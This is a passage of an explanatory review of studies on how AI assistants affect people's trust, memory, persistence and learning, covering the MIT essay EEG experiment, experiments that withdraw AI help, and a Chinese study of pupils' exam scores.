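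People seem to need outside feedback to judge how reliable an AI is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with an AI assistant. For the first four, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

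This suggests that the feedback in the third Wharton experiment accounted for much of its effect, although the two designs differ. Jones and colleagues told their assistant to persuade people, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave an answer and a short explanation when asked. The result also weakens the argument that deferring to AI is rational. Comparing the chatbot's accuracy with your own is a good rule, but people could not judge the assistant's accuracy from talking to it. A student who gets homework marks back two weeks later has similar trouble judging a chatbot's accuracy.

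Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones, which the Wharton experiments did not do. People followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the gap does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a teacher. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a high need for cognition resisted best.

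### Right answers are not learning

The break-even calculation counts only correct answers, which are a poor measure of success in education. An instructor who sets a problem usually knows the answer already and wants the student to practise finding it. If a chatbot is always right, a student who copies everything gets full marks, and the calculation shows only a benefit, even if the student can't solve the next problem alone. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw named education and health care as fields where we don't want people to surrender their thinking. Shaw also told The Capitol Forum that students who do so "may never develop those skills in the first place".

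The Wharton experiments could not check that prediction because they included no teaching and no later test. Almost all of the scores from people who had a chatbot are assisted performance.

The one exception is the puzzle without a chatbot that Shaw and Nave placed at random among the others in the second and third experiments. Participants with no time limit, rewards or feedback solved it 46.9% of the time in the second experiment and 42.4% in the third. In the first experiment, people who never had a chatbot solved 45.8% of their puzzles. So there is no clear sign that a few minutes with a chatbot made people worse at reasoning without one. But this is a very weak test, because each person answered only one such puzzle, sometimes before using the chatbot. Shaw and Nave included it as a baseline rather than to look for lasting harm.

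## The 2025 MIT experiment on essay writing with ChatGPT

Articles about the committee's report often cite another "MIT study" on AI and thinking, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays, some of them with a chatbot. Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the work, is a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab. None of the researchers were on MIT's committee, and the committee did not cite the experiment.

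Unlike the Wharton experiments, this one ran for four months and ended with some of the ChatGPT users writing without it. It therefore comes closer to testing what students can still do alone.

### Three groups, then a swap

The participants came from five universities around Boston and were about 23 years old on average. Kosmyna and colleagues randomly assigned 18 of them to each of three groups. One group could use only ChatGPT to write, another could use any website except AI tools, and the third had no tools.

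In each of three sessions, participants chose one of three essay prompts from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and had 20 minutes to write while wearing a headset with 32 electrodes. One prompt was "Is having too many choices a problem?" After they finished, an interviewer asked them, among other things, to quote a sentence from their essay without looking at it and to say how much of the essay was their own.

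Eighteen people returned for an optional fourth session, in which the researchers swapped their conditions without warning. Nine who had used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions now wrote without tools, and nine who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about. The search-engine group had no fourth session.

### What the recordings measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltages on the scalp that arise when many brain cells are active together. Kosmyna's team used them to estimate "connectivity", which Kosmyna described to WBUR (2025) as "which area of the brain talks to which area", and how much.

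More literally, the team estimated how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another a moment later. For two electrodes A and B, the calculation looks roughly like this:

*B*(*t*) = *b*₁*B*(*t* − 1) + … + *b*₅*B*(*t* − 5) + *a*₁*A*(*t* − 1) + … + *a*₅*A*(*t* − 5) + error

Here *t* is the reading number. The headset took 500 readings a second, so five past readings cover a hundredth of a second. The analysis treats A as influencing B if the *a* terms are large; if they are all zero, A's recent past adds nothing to the prediction of B. The researchers did this for all 1,024 pairings of the 32 electrodes and then split the results by frequency. The bands that matter most for their argument are theta and alpha. Theta waves, at four to eight cycles a second, tend to strengthen when people have to hold more in mind. Alpha waves, at eight to twelve, often accompany attention to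 one's own thoughts.

One brain region's activity can predict another's even when the two aren't communicating. This can happen if a third region drives both but reaches one slightly earlier. EEG is also poor at locating activity deep in the brain. Kosmyna and colleagues acknowledged this limit, citing the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories. The recordings cover only the time spent writing, so they can't show whether someone remembered or understood anything afterwards.

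### Connectivity, quoting and ownership

Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools. Total connectivity was 34% to 48% lower in the search-engine group, depending on the frequency band, and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group's gap also varied by band. In the alpha band, Kosmyna and colleagues counted 79 significant connections for the group without tools and 42 for the ChatGPT group. In the slower part of the beta band (waves faster than alpha, associated with concentration and movement), the ChatGPT group's total was only 7% lower.

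The interviews produced the results that are easiest to understand. Each number is out of 18 people:

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
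| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The zero in the first row became famous, and chance can't explain a gap that large. But people didn't expect the question in session 1. Once they did, most of the ChatGPT group could answer it. If the tool made no difference, a gap as large as the one in session 3 would still occur about 7% of the time. So using ChatGPT did not make people unable to remember their essays. It seems more likely that they paid little attention to the exact wording until they had a reason to.

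People rarely memorize a sentence they have pasted, so copying can explain much of the failure, but not all of it. One participant said ChatGPT had "helped with grammar checking, but everything else came from the brain", and half the group claimed full ownership in session 1, yet none of them produced a correct quotation. Either some participants overstated their own contribution, or even light use of the chatbot drew their attention away from the wording.

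The ownership results are weaker evidence of harm. In session 1, more people in the ChatGPT group than in the search-engine group claimed full ownership of their essays, although three ChatGPT users said the essay was not theirs at all. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted the ChatGPT group's answers as a "diminished sense of cognitive agency". *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed published critique, replied that the answers may simply be accurate. For example, someone who lets a chatbot write half an essay is correct to say that half of it is theirs.

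### What happened when the groups swapped

The fourth session matters most for education because it could show whether the effects of using ChatGPT last after people stop. But Kosmyna and colleagues reported that session's main behavioral result in two opposite ways.

In the results section, seven of the nine people writing without tools quoted their essay correctly, compared with one of the nine using ChatGPT. On this account, most former ChatGPT users could quote their essays as soon as they wrote their own sentences, and most people who had never used the chatbot lost the ability when they got it. The researchers swapped the two groups' figures in the discussion section, where they wrote that only one of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote correctly and concluded that removing AI had "significantly impaired" them.

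Stanković and colleagues pointed out this contradiction. It affects the conclusion more than any of the statistical problems do, since one version suggests a lasting effect and the other suggests none. The results section may be correct, because it describes the people who struggled to quote as using ChatGPT to improve their earlier essays. But the abstract agrees with the discussion, and only the original data can show which version is correct.

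A less famous result is better evidence of a lasting effect. The researchers asked participants whether they recognized the three topics they had written about in earlier sessions. All nine who had written without tools recognized every topic, compared with three of the nine who had used ChatGPT. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, recognizing an essay topic is a limited test of memory, and the result covers only people who chose to return.

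Human teachers and an AI grader both gave high scores to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote without it. But Kosmyna and colleagues were concerned that these essays repeated phrases from the earlier ChatGPT sessions and covered a narrower set of ideas. One of their examples is "before speaking", in essays on whether we should always think before we speak, though almost anyone might use that phrase on that topic, especially when writing about it for the second time.

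The brain recordings are also hard to interpret. When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their alpha-band connectivity was lower than that of the no-tools group in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign of under-engagement. But the former ChatGPT users were writing their first essay without tools in the experiment, while the other group had been practicing. It would be fairer to compare first attempts. The former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than the no-tools group did in its first session, perhaps because they already knew the task and the topic. Nobody recorded them writing unaided before they were given ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether their connectivity had fallen.

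The nine people who received ChatGPT for the first time had surprisingly high theta connectivity. It totaled 1.087, while the original ChatGPT group never exceeded 0.394, so using a chatbot does not always result in low connectivity. The researchers suggested that students may benefit from writing on their own before using AI. They also offered a simpler explanation, that a new tool takes more effort to use.

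### Cognitive debt

Kosmyna and colleagues called the long-term danger "cognitive debt". They wrote that it builds up when repeated reliance on AI "replaces the effortful cognitive processes required for independent thinking". A person avoids mental effort now but later becomes less critical, less creative and easier to manipulate. Cognitive debt might result from repeated cognitive surrender, which is how a person responds to a particular answer.

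In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham used the same metaphor for software, comparing shipping hasty code to taking on debt because a team saves time at first and loses it later on repairs, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). The comparison works well for code, where engineers can find the hasty parts and fix them. In the essay experiment, the evidence of debt was mainly the repeated phrases and narrow ideas in the fourth session, a finding the researchers described as preliminary. They did not measure how easily participants could be manipulated, or follow them after the study to see whether the predicted harms appeared.

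Other researchers have since given the term different meanings. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes a cycle in which students who delegate work become less able to do it and so delegate more. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which presents a mathematical model, defines the debt as the accumulated AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, check or correct alone. In the model, deliberate practice reduces the debt. This definition is easier to test than the original one. An instructor could compare a student's homework with their work on a similar problem without AI, and treat the difference as the debt. Some software researchers use the term for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own program.

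### Does lower connectivity mean less learning?

The argument from brain activity to learning is that lower connectivity means people put in less mental effort, and that less effort means they learn less.

The first step is plausible here because composing an argument from memory is harder than choosing among paragraphs a chatbot has written, so we would expect the brain to work differently. But the participants without tools also had to type every word, while many ChatGPT users read, copied and pasted. Kosmyna and colleagues noted that planning the movements of typing may have contributed to the differences in the beta band. Stanković and colleagues added that changes in theta and alpha connectivity could reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or low motivation.

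The second step is much weaker, because the search-engine group had considerably lower connectivity than people without tools but quoted their essays almost as well in session 1. Kosmyna and colleagues linked the ChatGPT group's poor quoting to reduced theta and alpha connectivity. But in their direct comparison with the search-engine group, the ChatGPT group had slightly more theta connectivity (0.920 against 0.826) and about the same alpha connectivity. If weak theta connectivity explained poor memory, the search-engine group should have done worse.

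The researchers also interpreted lower connectivity differently in different places. When it declined over the ChatGPT group's three sessions, they called this "consistent with a neural efficiency adaptation", meaning that practiced brains need less activity for the same task. When former ChatGPT users had lower connectivity than practiced writers, they called it under-engagement. They also cited earlier research in which very strong connections between some frontal regions were associated with poor writing. Each interpretation could be right in its own context, but if so, we can't tell from connectivity alone whether a student is learning well, struggling or coasting.

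Brain recordings could still help if researchers gave students the same lesson, recorded them during it, and tested them without AI a month later. They could then check whether the students with higher connectivity remembered more. The essay experiment included neither a lesson nor a test of learning. The closest thing to a test of understanding was an interview question asking participants to summarize their main arguments, but the researchers did not report the answers, as Stanković and colleagues noted. Those answers would probably have been more informative than the quotations, because a student can understand an argument thoroughly and forget the exact sentence.

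### Sample size and statistics

Stanković and colleagues calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups. At the more common and less demanding target of 80%, the same calculation gives about 100 people, still nearly twice as many as took part. The objection applies to the brain recordings and especially to the fourth session, which had nine people in each group, but not to the quoting result from session 1, where the difference was far larger than medium. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic relied on only two to four essays per group.

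The number of comparisons is a separate problem. With the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 will appear significant by chance when there is no real difference, so 1,024 comparisons would produce about 51 false positives. Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but the critics could not tell from this description which results had been corrected.

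They also warned against treating the total number of significant connections as a measure of how hard a brain was working. A connection counts as significant when it is stronger in one group than in the other, so the total doesn't measure the connections' absolute strength. The counts are also not always consistent. Kosmyna and colleagues reported 65 theta-band connections for the group without tools and 29 for the ChatGPT group, but then wrote that no theta connection was stronger in the ChatGPT group.

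The critics accused the researchers of emphasizing results that fit their hypothesis. For example, Kosmyna and colleagues wrote in their conclusions that people without tools "reported higher satisfaction", but in session 1, 15 people in that group were satisfied with their essays, compared with 17 in the ChatGPT group and all 18 in the search-engine group.

Stanković and colleagues suggested adding participants who write on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, to separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of practice. They also recommended allowing more time. One participant reported going back to ChatGPT for lack of time, and the critics thought time pressure may have made people rely on their tools more than they normally would.

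### The headlines and the authors' reply

The public heard about the experiment before other scientists had reviewed it. A week after its release, Time covered it in *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (Chow, 2025), although the experiment did not test critical thinking. By 25 June, Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* had reported that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small study.

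Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) published a page of answers for journalists, *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*. The answer to whether chatbots make us "dumber" begins with "No!" They asked the press not to write of "brain rot", "harm" or "damage", a request Willison (2025) quoted on 21 June. A longer list on the page also rules out "brain damage" and "terrifying findings". They also complained that many people had used language models to summarize the paper.

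The researchers were right that the experiment did not show brain damage. It recorded brain activity during a task, and lower activity while using a tool is not a sign of injury. But their own wording encouraged some of the alarm. The paper has a section titled "Cognitive 'Deficiency'", and its abstract refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills". On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers softened this to a need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills" and asked readers to treat all the conclusions as preliminary. The site also lists Time among the outlets that avoided sensational headlines.

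Kosmyna went further in an interview with Time, quoted in *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025), saying that introducing chatbots in kindergarten would be "absolutely bad and detrimental" because "developing brains are at the highest risk". This may be true, but the experiment only included adults.

In their list of limitations, the researchers accept several of the criticisms, including the small sample from a single area and the need to study longer-term effects. The list omits the statistical corrections and the contradictory quoting results.

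The paper still appears to be a preprint, a version released before peer review. In 2025, Kosmyna and Hauptmann said review had begun and could take up to two years. *PAUSE* (September 2026) and the Media Lab's page about the study both still label it a preprint. The team had also collected data for a second experiment, on "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and AI writes it. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the essay experiment with more people. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026) still cited the original 54 participants and the 18 who came back.

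## Experiments that give people an AI assistant and then remove it

In the essay experiment, only nine people wrote alone after months with ChatGPT. Other researchers have since run larger experiments with a similar design. They randomly choose who gets an AI assistant for a task, then have everyone work without one. If the people who had the assistant then do worse than the others, the assistant is the likely cause, because the groups should otherwise be alike.

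These experiments are the most direct test so far of the MIT committee's claim that students "fall back on AI at the first hint of struggle". Because participants have no AI in the last stage, the experiments can show whether people give up more often after using it, but not whether they turn to it sooner the next time.

### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In two of them, people solved fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to three-step calculations. Some participants had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The window disappeared after about ten minutes, with three problems left.

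People could skip any problem, and they knew that wrong answers would not cost them money. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as giving up. The third experiment followed the same plan with reading questions from SAT practice material. These are the results for the final three problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
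| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Second fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second fraction experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to select people who could do basic fractions. But a participant with GPT-5 could pass that check by copying. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The researchers pointed this out, and in the second experiment they tested everyone before handing out the AI. The gap in problems solved then fell from 17 points to 6.

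Press coverage relied on the larger numbers. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026), a Fast Company article that Carnegie Mellon reprinted, reported that people who lost the AI abandoned problems "twice as often". Despite the title, the experiments didn't measure brain activity. That figure is roughly right for the first experiment, but in the larger and better-designed one the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

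### Learning a new programming library

Most adults learned fractions at school, so the fraction experiments mainly test how well people use an old skill, whereas students are usually trying to learn a new one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined people learning a new skill. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several jobs at once.

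The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. All had instructions and could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. They had to find errors, read code and explain concepts, but not write any code, because the researchers did not want to penalize minor syntax errors.

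The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Both figures are large. The gap is about 0.74 SD, compared with 0.20 SD for problems solved in the second fraction experiment. But each group had only 26 people, so the true gap could be quite different.

The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although all of them completed the second program and four people without AI ran out of time. Screen recordings showed that some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. A newer tool that edits the code directly would probably save more time, but Shen and Tamkin expected it to reduce learning further.

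Not every experiment of this kind finds harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people with AI did no worse after losing it, and those with less education did modestly better. But the follow-up questions were about the task they had just finished, so participants could have remembered a good answer that AI helped them reach without being able to solve a new problem.

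### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group told Liu and colleagues that they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, 27% said they had mainly used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. On the final problems, those who asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had the assistant (77% and 7%).

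The people who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers before the experiment began, so comparing them doesn't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. People who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the group that never had one. Neither group used the assistant, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more diligent from the start. The test at the beginning did not reveal this, perhaps because it had only three easy problems. People who asked for answers may have differed in the opposite direction, for example by wanting to finish quickly.

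The random assignment gives a rough way to separate the effect of AI from these differences. If the assistant had no effect on people who ignored it or only asked for hints, the whole 6-point gap between the two groups would come from the 61% who asked for answers. They would have lost an average of 6 ÷ 0.61, or about 10 points. They scored 12 points below the group without AI, so most of their deficit would be caused by the AI. However, the experiment did not establish that hints were harmless.

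Shen and Tamkin found a similar split among programmers. They sorted people in the AI group by what they asked and how often:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
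| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for code with explanations, asked about code they had generated, or asked only about concepts averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. The slowest and lowest-scoring people asked the assistant many questions, but to solve problems rather than understand them. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

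These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. A strong programmer may ask about concepts because they can already write most of the code, while someone who keeps asking for fixes may be struggling. Anthropic said its analysis does not show that the way people used AI caused the difference in learning. The same caution applies to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which reports two more studies in which people who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better alone afterwards.

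Experiments that change how people use AI and then test them would give better evidence, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes one. Participants who received metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback about their own thinking, relied on the assistant for fewer answers and later scored higher without it. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either reliance or scores. Participants who had ordinary AI scored 62% on the unaided test and those who had none scored 65%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result is compatible with a sizeable harm or a modest benefit, but it suggests that access to AI does not always lower unaided scores by a large amount.

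### Missed practice, lost motivation or a missing tool

People might do worse after losing an AI assistant for at least three reasons. They may have practiced less, they may have become less willing to try, or the sudden change may have disrupted their work. The reason matters for teaching because a student who missed practice needs more of it, and one who has become less willing to try has a harder problem, while the effect of a disruption might pass in a few minutes.

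Missed practice explains the programming results well. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user only one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning something the quiz would test. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors, as we would expect if the AI users had found fewer errors themselves.

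It could also explain part of the fraction results. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also a practice problem. People without AI had already worked through that calculation, while many in the AI group had only received the answer.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) looked at practice more closely in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They gave 124 people puzzles that required putting six objects in order by following a set of rules. For 20 minutes, some participants could press a button to reveal the correct position of one object, for a small deduction from their score. The researchers varied the deduction, and people made twice as many requests on average when it was smaller.

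When everyone later worked without help, all groups were about equally accurate, but people who had previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. The share of time people spent thinking before their first request weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. This fits the missed-practice explanation, but it could also be that people who were learning quickly needed help later or not at all.

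The "AI" in this experiment was only a button that gave correct answers. An answer key might have had the same effect, both here and in the fraction experiments. None of these researchers compared a chatbot with an answer key, so we can't tell how much of the harm is specific to AI.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on motivation. They suggested that people who get instant answers start to find working without help slow, and that people who don't work alone never learn what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers did not measure how hard the problems felt or how capable people thought they were.

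The researchers measured skipping, which they described as independent of ability. That seems too strong, since people are more likely to skip a problem they don't know how to solve. Skipped problems also counted as unsolved. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and got 23% wrong, while the other group skipped 11% and got 15% wrong. Skipping therefore accounts for about half of the 17-point gap in unsolved problems, and wrong answers account for the rest. In the second experiment, skipping and wrong answers each account for 3 points of the gap. So motivation alone can't explain the results, unless unmotivated people also made more careless mistakes.

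Liu and colleagues tried to rule out the disruption of losing a tool as an explanation for their results. In the second fraction experiment and the reading experiment, people without AI also had a panel beside the problems, and it disappeared when the AI group's chat window did. But the panel held only general tips or three solved examples that everyone had already seen, so losing it is much less disruptive than losing an assistant that answers every question. The AI group did know that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

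The groups in the second fraction experiment also received different instructions. The researchers urged people without AI to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the assistant. Some of the AI group may have had no paper in front of them when the assistant was removed. The final test had only three problems, which left little room to see a recovery. If a longer test showed the gap closing after five or six problems, disruption would be the best explanation.

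Some participants may also have cheated. In early trials of the programming experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and firmer warnings only reduced this to a quarter. They moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues recruited online and asked people not to use outside help. Anyone in the group without AI who used a chatbot throughout would have raised that group's final score and made the harm from AI look larger.

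### Do the effects last?

All the experiments described so far tested people within about an hour. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed the same 67 people for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, judged them again, and judged new items alone.

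People were 21 percentage points more accurate on average with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone right after talking to it, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fabricated items, and they recognized real news about as well as before.

Participants' accuracy at the start of each session is better evidence of lasting effects, because by then they had gone two weeks without the experiment's chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but this could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. So there is no sign that a month of these conversations taught people to spot fabricated news, and no clear evidence that they got worse at it.

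The sharper decline at the end of sessions suggests a temporary effect. Rani and colleagues named short-term dependency and tiredness as possible causes. Sessions took about 40 minutes, and in the later two the researchers lengthened the final part from four items to six. More importantly, the experiment had no group that did the same task without the chatbot, so we can't tell whether people would have declined anyway, from boredom or because the later items happened to be harder.

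Cramer opens *AI's impact on cognitive ability* with the claim that the more you let AI think for you, the less capable you are alone, but the researchers did not compare people who used more AI with people who used less.

The conversations contain a possible sign of a growing habit. Rani and colleagues counted phrases such as "you're right" and found that participants agreed with the chatbot in 20.9% of cases in the first session and 28.5% in the last. But before the study, the researchers had removed every item that the chatbot judged wrongly, so participants may have been learning, correctly, that it was reliable. Their answers to open-ended questions about the chatbot are also hard to interpret. The paper twice quotes one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive", once as evidence of growing skepticism toward AI and once as evidence of growing dependence on it.

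People whose chatbot had asked them guiding questions did somewhat better on fabricated items afterwards, though they had tended to do worse during the conversation. Danry suggested building chatbots that ask such questions. The idea is reasonable to test, but the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, and this result barely reached statistical significance.

The programming experiment gives more reason to expect a lasting gap, though in knowledge rather than habits. A programmer who didn't learn how Trio works still won't know the next day unless they study it. A student who copies problem sets all semester could develop many such gaps while remaining just as willing to work. However, the quiz came right after the task, and people without AI may have forgotten much of what they learned within a week, which would narrow the gap.

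The evidence for a lasting change in persistence is weaker. To show that a habit had formed, researchers would need to find that the effect grows with repeated use, lasts through a break, and appears when people are free to choose whether to use AI. The fraction and reading experiments tested none of these. Liu and colleagues said they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours, though they warned that it could build up over years and be hard to reverse. That warning is a hypothesis about what would happen if ten minutes of AI use were repeated thousands of times. People might equally get used to switching between working with AI and working alone.

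The longer-term evidence is mixed in quality. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the colon. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time afterwards. These were experienced specialists who already had the skill, so a lack of practice as beginners can't explain the drop. But the study only compared two periods, and other things at the clinics may have changed between them.

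## Two large studies of pupils who chose to use AI for schoolwork

The experiments described so far lasted between ten minutes and four months, and researchers decided who would get AI. Two studies from June 2026 cover years of ordinary schoolwork, in which young people chose whether to use AI. One team combined a survey about AI with school records from a Chinese county. The other looked for signs of AI use in ten years of data from an American maths platform.

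### Homework and exams in one Chinese county

Of the two studies, newspapers mentioned the Chinese one alongside the MIT report. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) analyzed up to 30 months of records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The county has more than a million people and an economic output of just under $6,000 per person.

In late June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they spent on it. The survey covered nine schools and 90% of the county's secondary pupils. Almost none used generative AI in September 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

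The bureau also supplied the pupils' marks. The pupils sit closed-book exams every month in seven to nine subjects. They collect and hand in their weekly homework on a digital platform, which records when they do each. The researchers could therefore compare homework, where pupils were free to use AI, with exams, where they could not.

### How difference-in-differences works

The difference-in-differences method compares how much AI users' exam marks changed after they started using AI with how much other pupils' marks changed over the same period. It compares changes because AI users may have been weaker all along, and because the exams may have become harder.

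Suppose a group of pupils averages 71 in September, starts using AI in October and averages 60 in March. Over the same months, a group that never uses AI goes from 70 to 68. The users lost 11 points, but the other group's fall suggests that they would have lost 2 points anyway. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

(60 − 71) − (68 − 70) = −11 − (−2) = −9

This is correct only if the users would have lost the same 2 points without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, but it is easier to believe if the two groups' marks moved together before anyone used AI.

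In the Chinese county, the average exam scores of pupils who had yet to start using AI were within about 0.2% of those of pupils who never used it, and followed the same trend. Pupils started in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues analyzed each month's starters separately and then averaged the results. They measured how each group's scores changed from the month before it started, and compared that with the change among pupils who still had not tried AI by June 2025.

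### Better homework, worse exams

The researchers reported scores as a percentage of the baseline mean, their term for the average score among pupils who were not using AI at the time. A fall of 20% therefore takes an average pupil from 100 to 80.

| Outcome | Change | Time since starting AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homework scores | up 18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | from 64 to about 45 minutes | 6–10 months |
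| Monthly exam scores | down 20% | 6–10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | down 24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | down 18% | 2 years or more |

The fall in monthly exam scores started small and grew for about six months, while homework times also fell. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils needed time to learn how to get their homework done with a general chatbot, and that gaps in their knowledge built up as they did so.

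A 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 8th percentile if everyone else's scores stayed the same. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes called the effect "extraordinarily large" and compared it with the 0.31 SD gain from AI tutoring in a leading Nigerian study.

Strömberg and colleagues recommend halving the 1.4 SD when comparing it with other research, because they averaged each pupil's marks across seven to nine subjects, while most other researchers test one. The standard deviation of these averages is only about half that of single-subject marks, because pupils' strong and weak subjects partly cancel out. The same loss in marks is therefore about twice as large when expressed in SD. Halving the figure gives 0.7 SD, a fall to about the 24th percentile. In mathematics alone the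 loss was 0.84 SD, which would take a pupil to about the 20th. Both effects are still very large, and more than twice the size of the gain in Nigeria.

The entrance-exam figures apply only to pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier, which makes them easy to misread. Among all the AI users who took these exams in June 2025, the average loss was about 7%. But Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, wrote that "overall student performance" had fallen by 24% on the high-school exam. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, began by saying that the 20% effect takes two years to emerge fully, but 20% is the figure for monthly exams, where the full effect took about six months to emerge.

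The average for the whole county, including pupils who did not use AI, fell much less. The researchers estimated that AI had lowered average monthly exam scores by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025, when many users had only just started. They suggested that this smaller fall was one reason schools had been slow to react. Another is that teachers usually see a pupil's marks in only one subject, where a drop of 20% is not very rare even without AI.

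### Homework outsourcing

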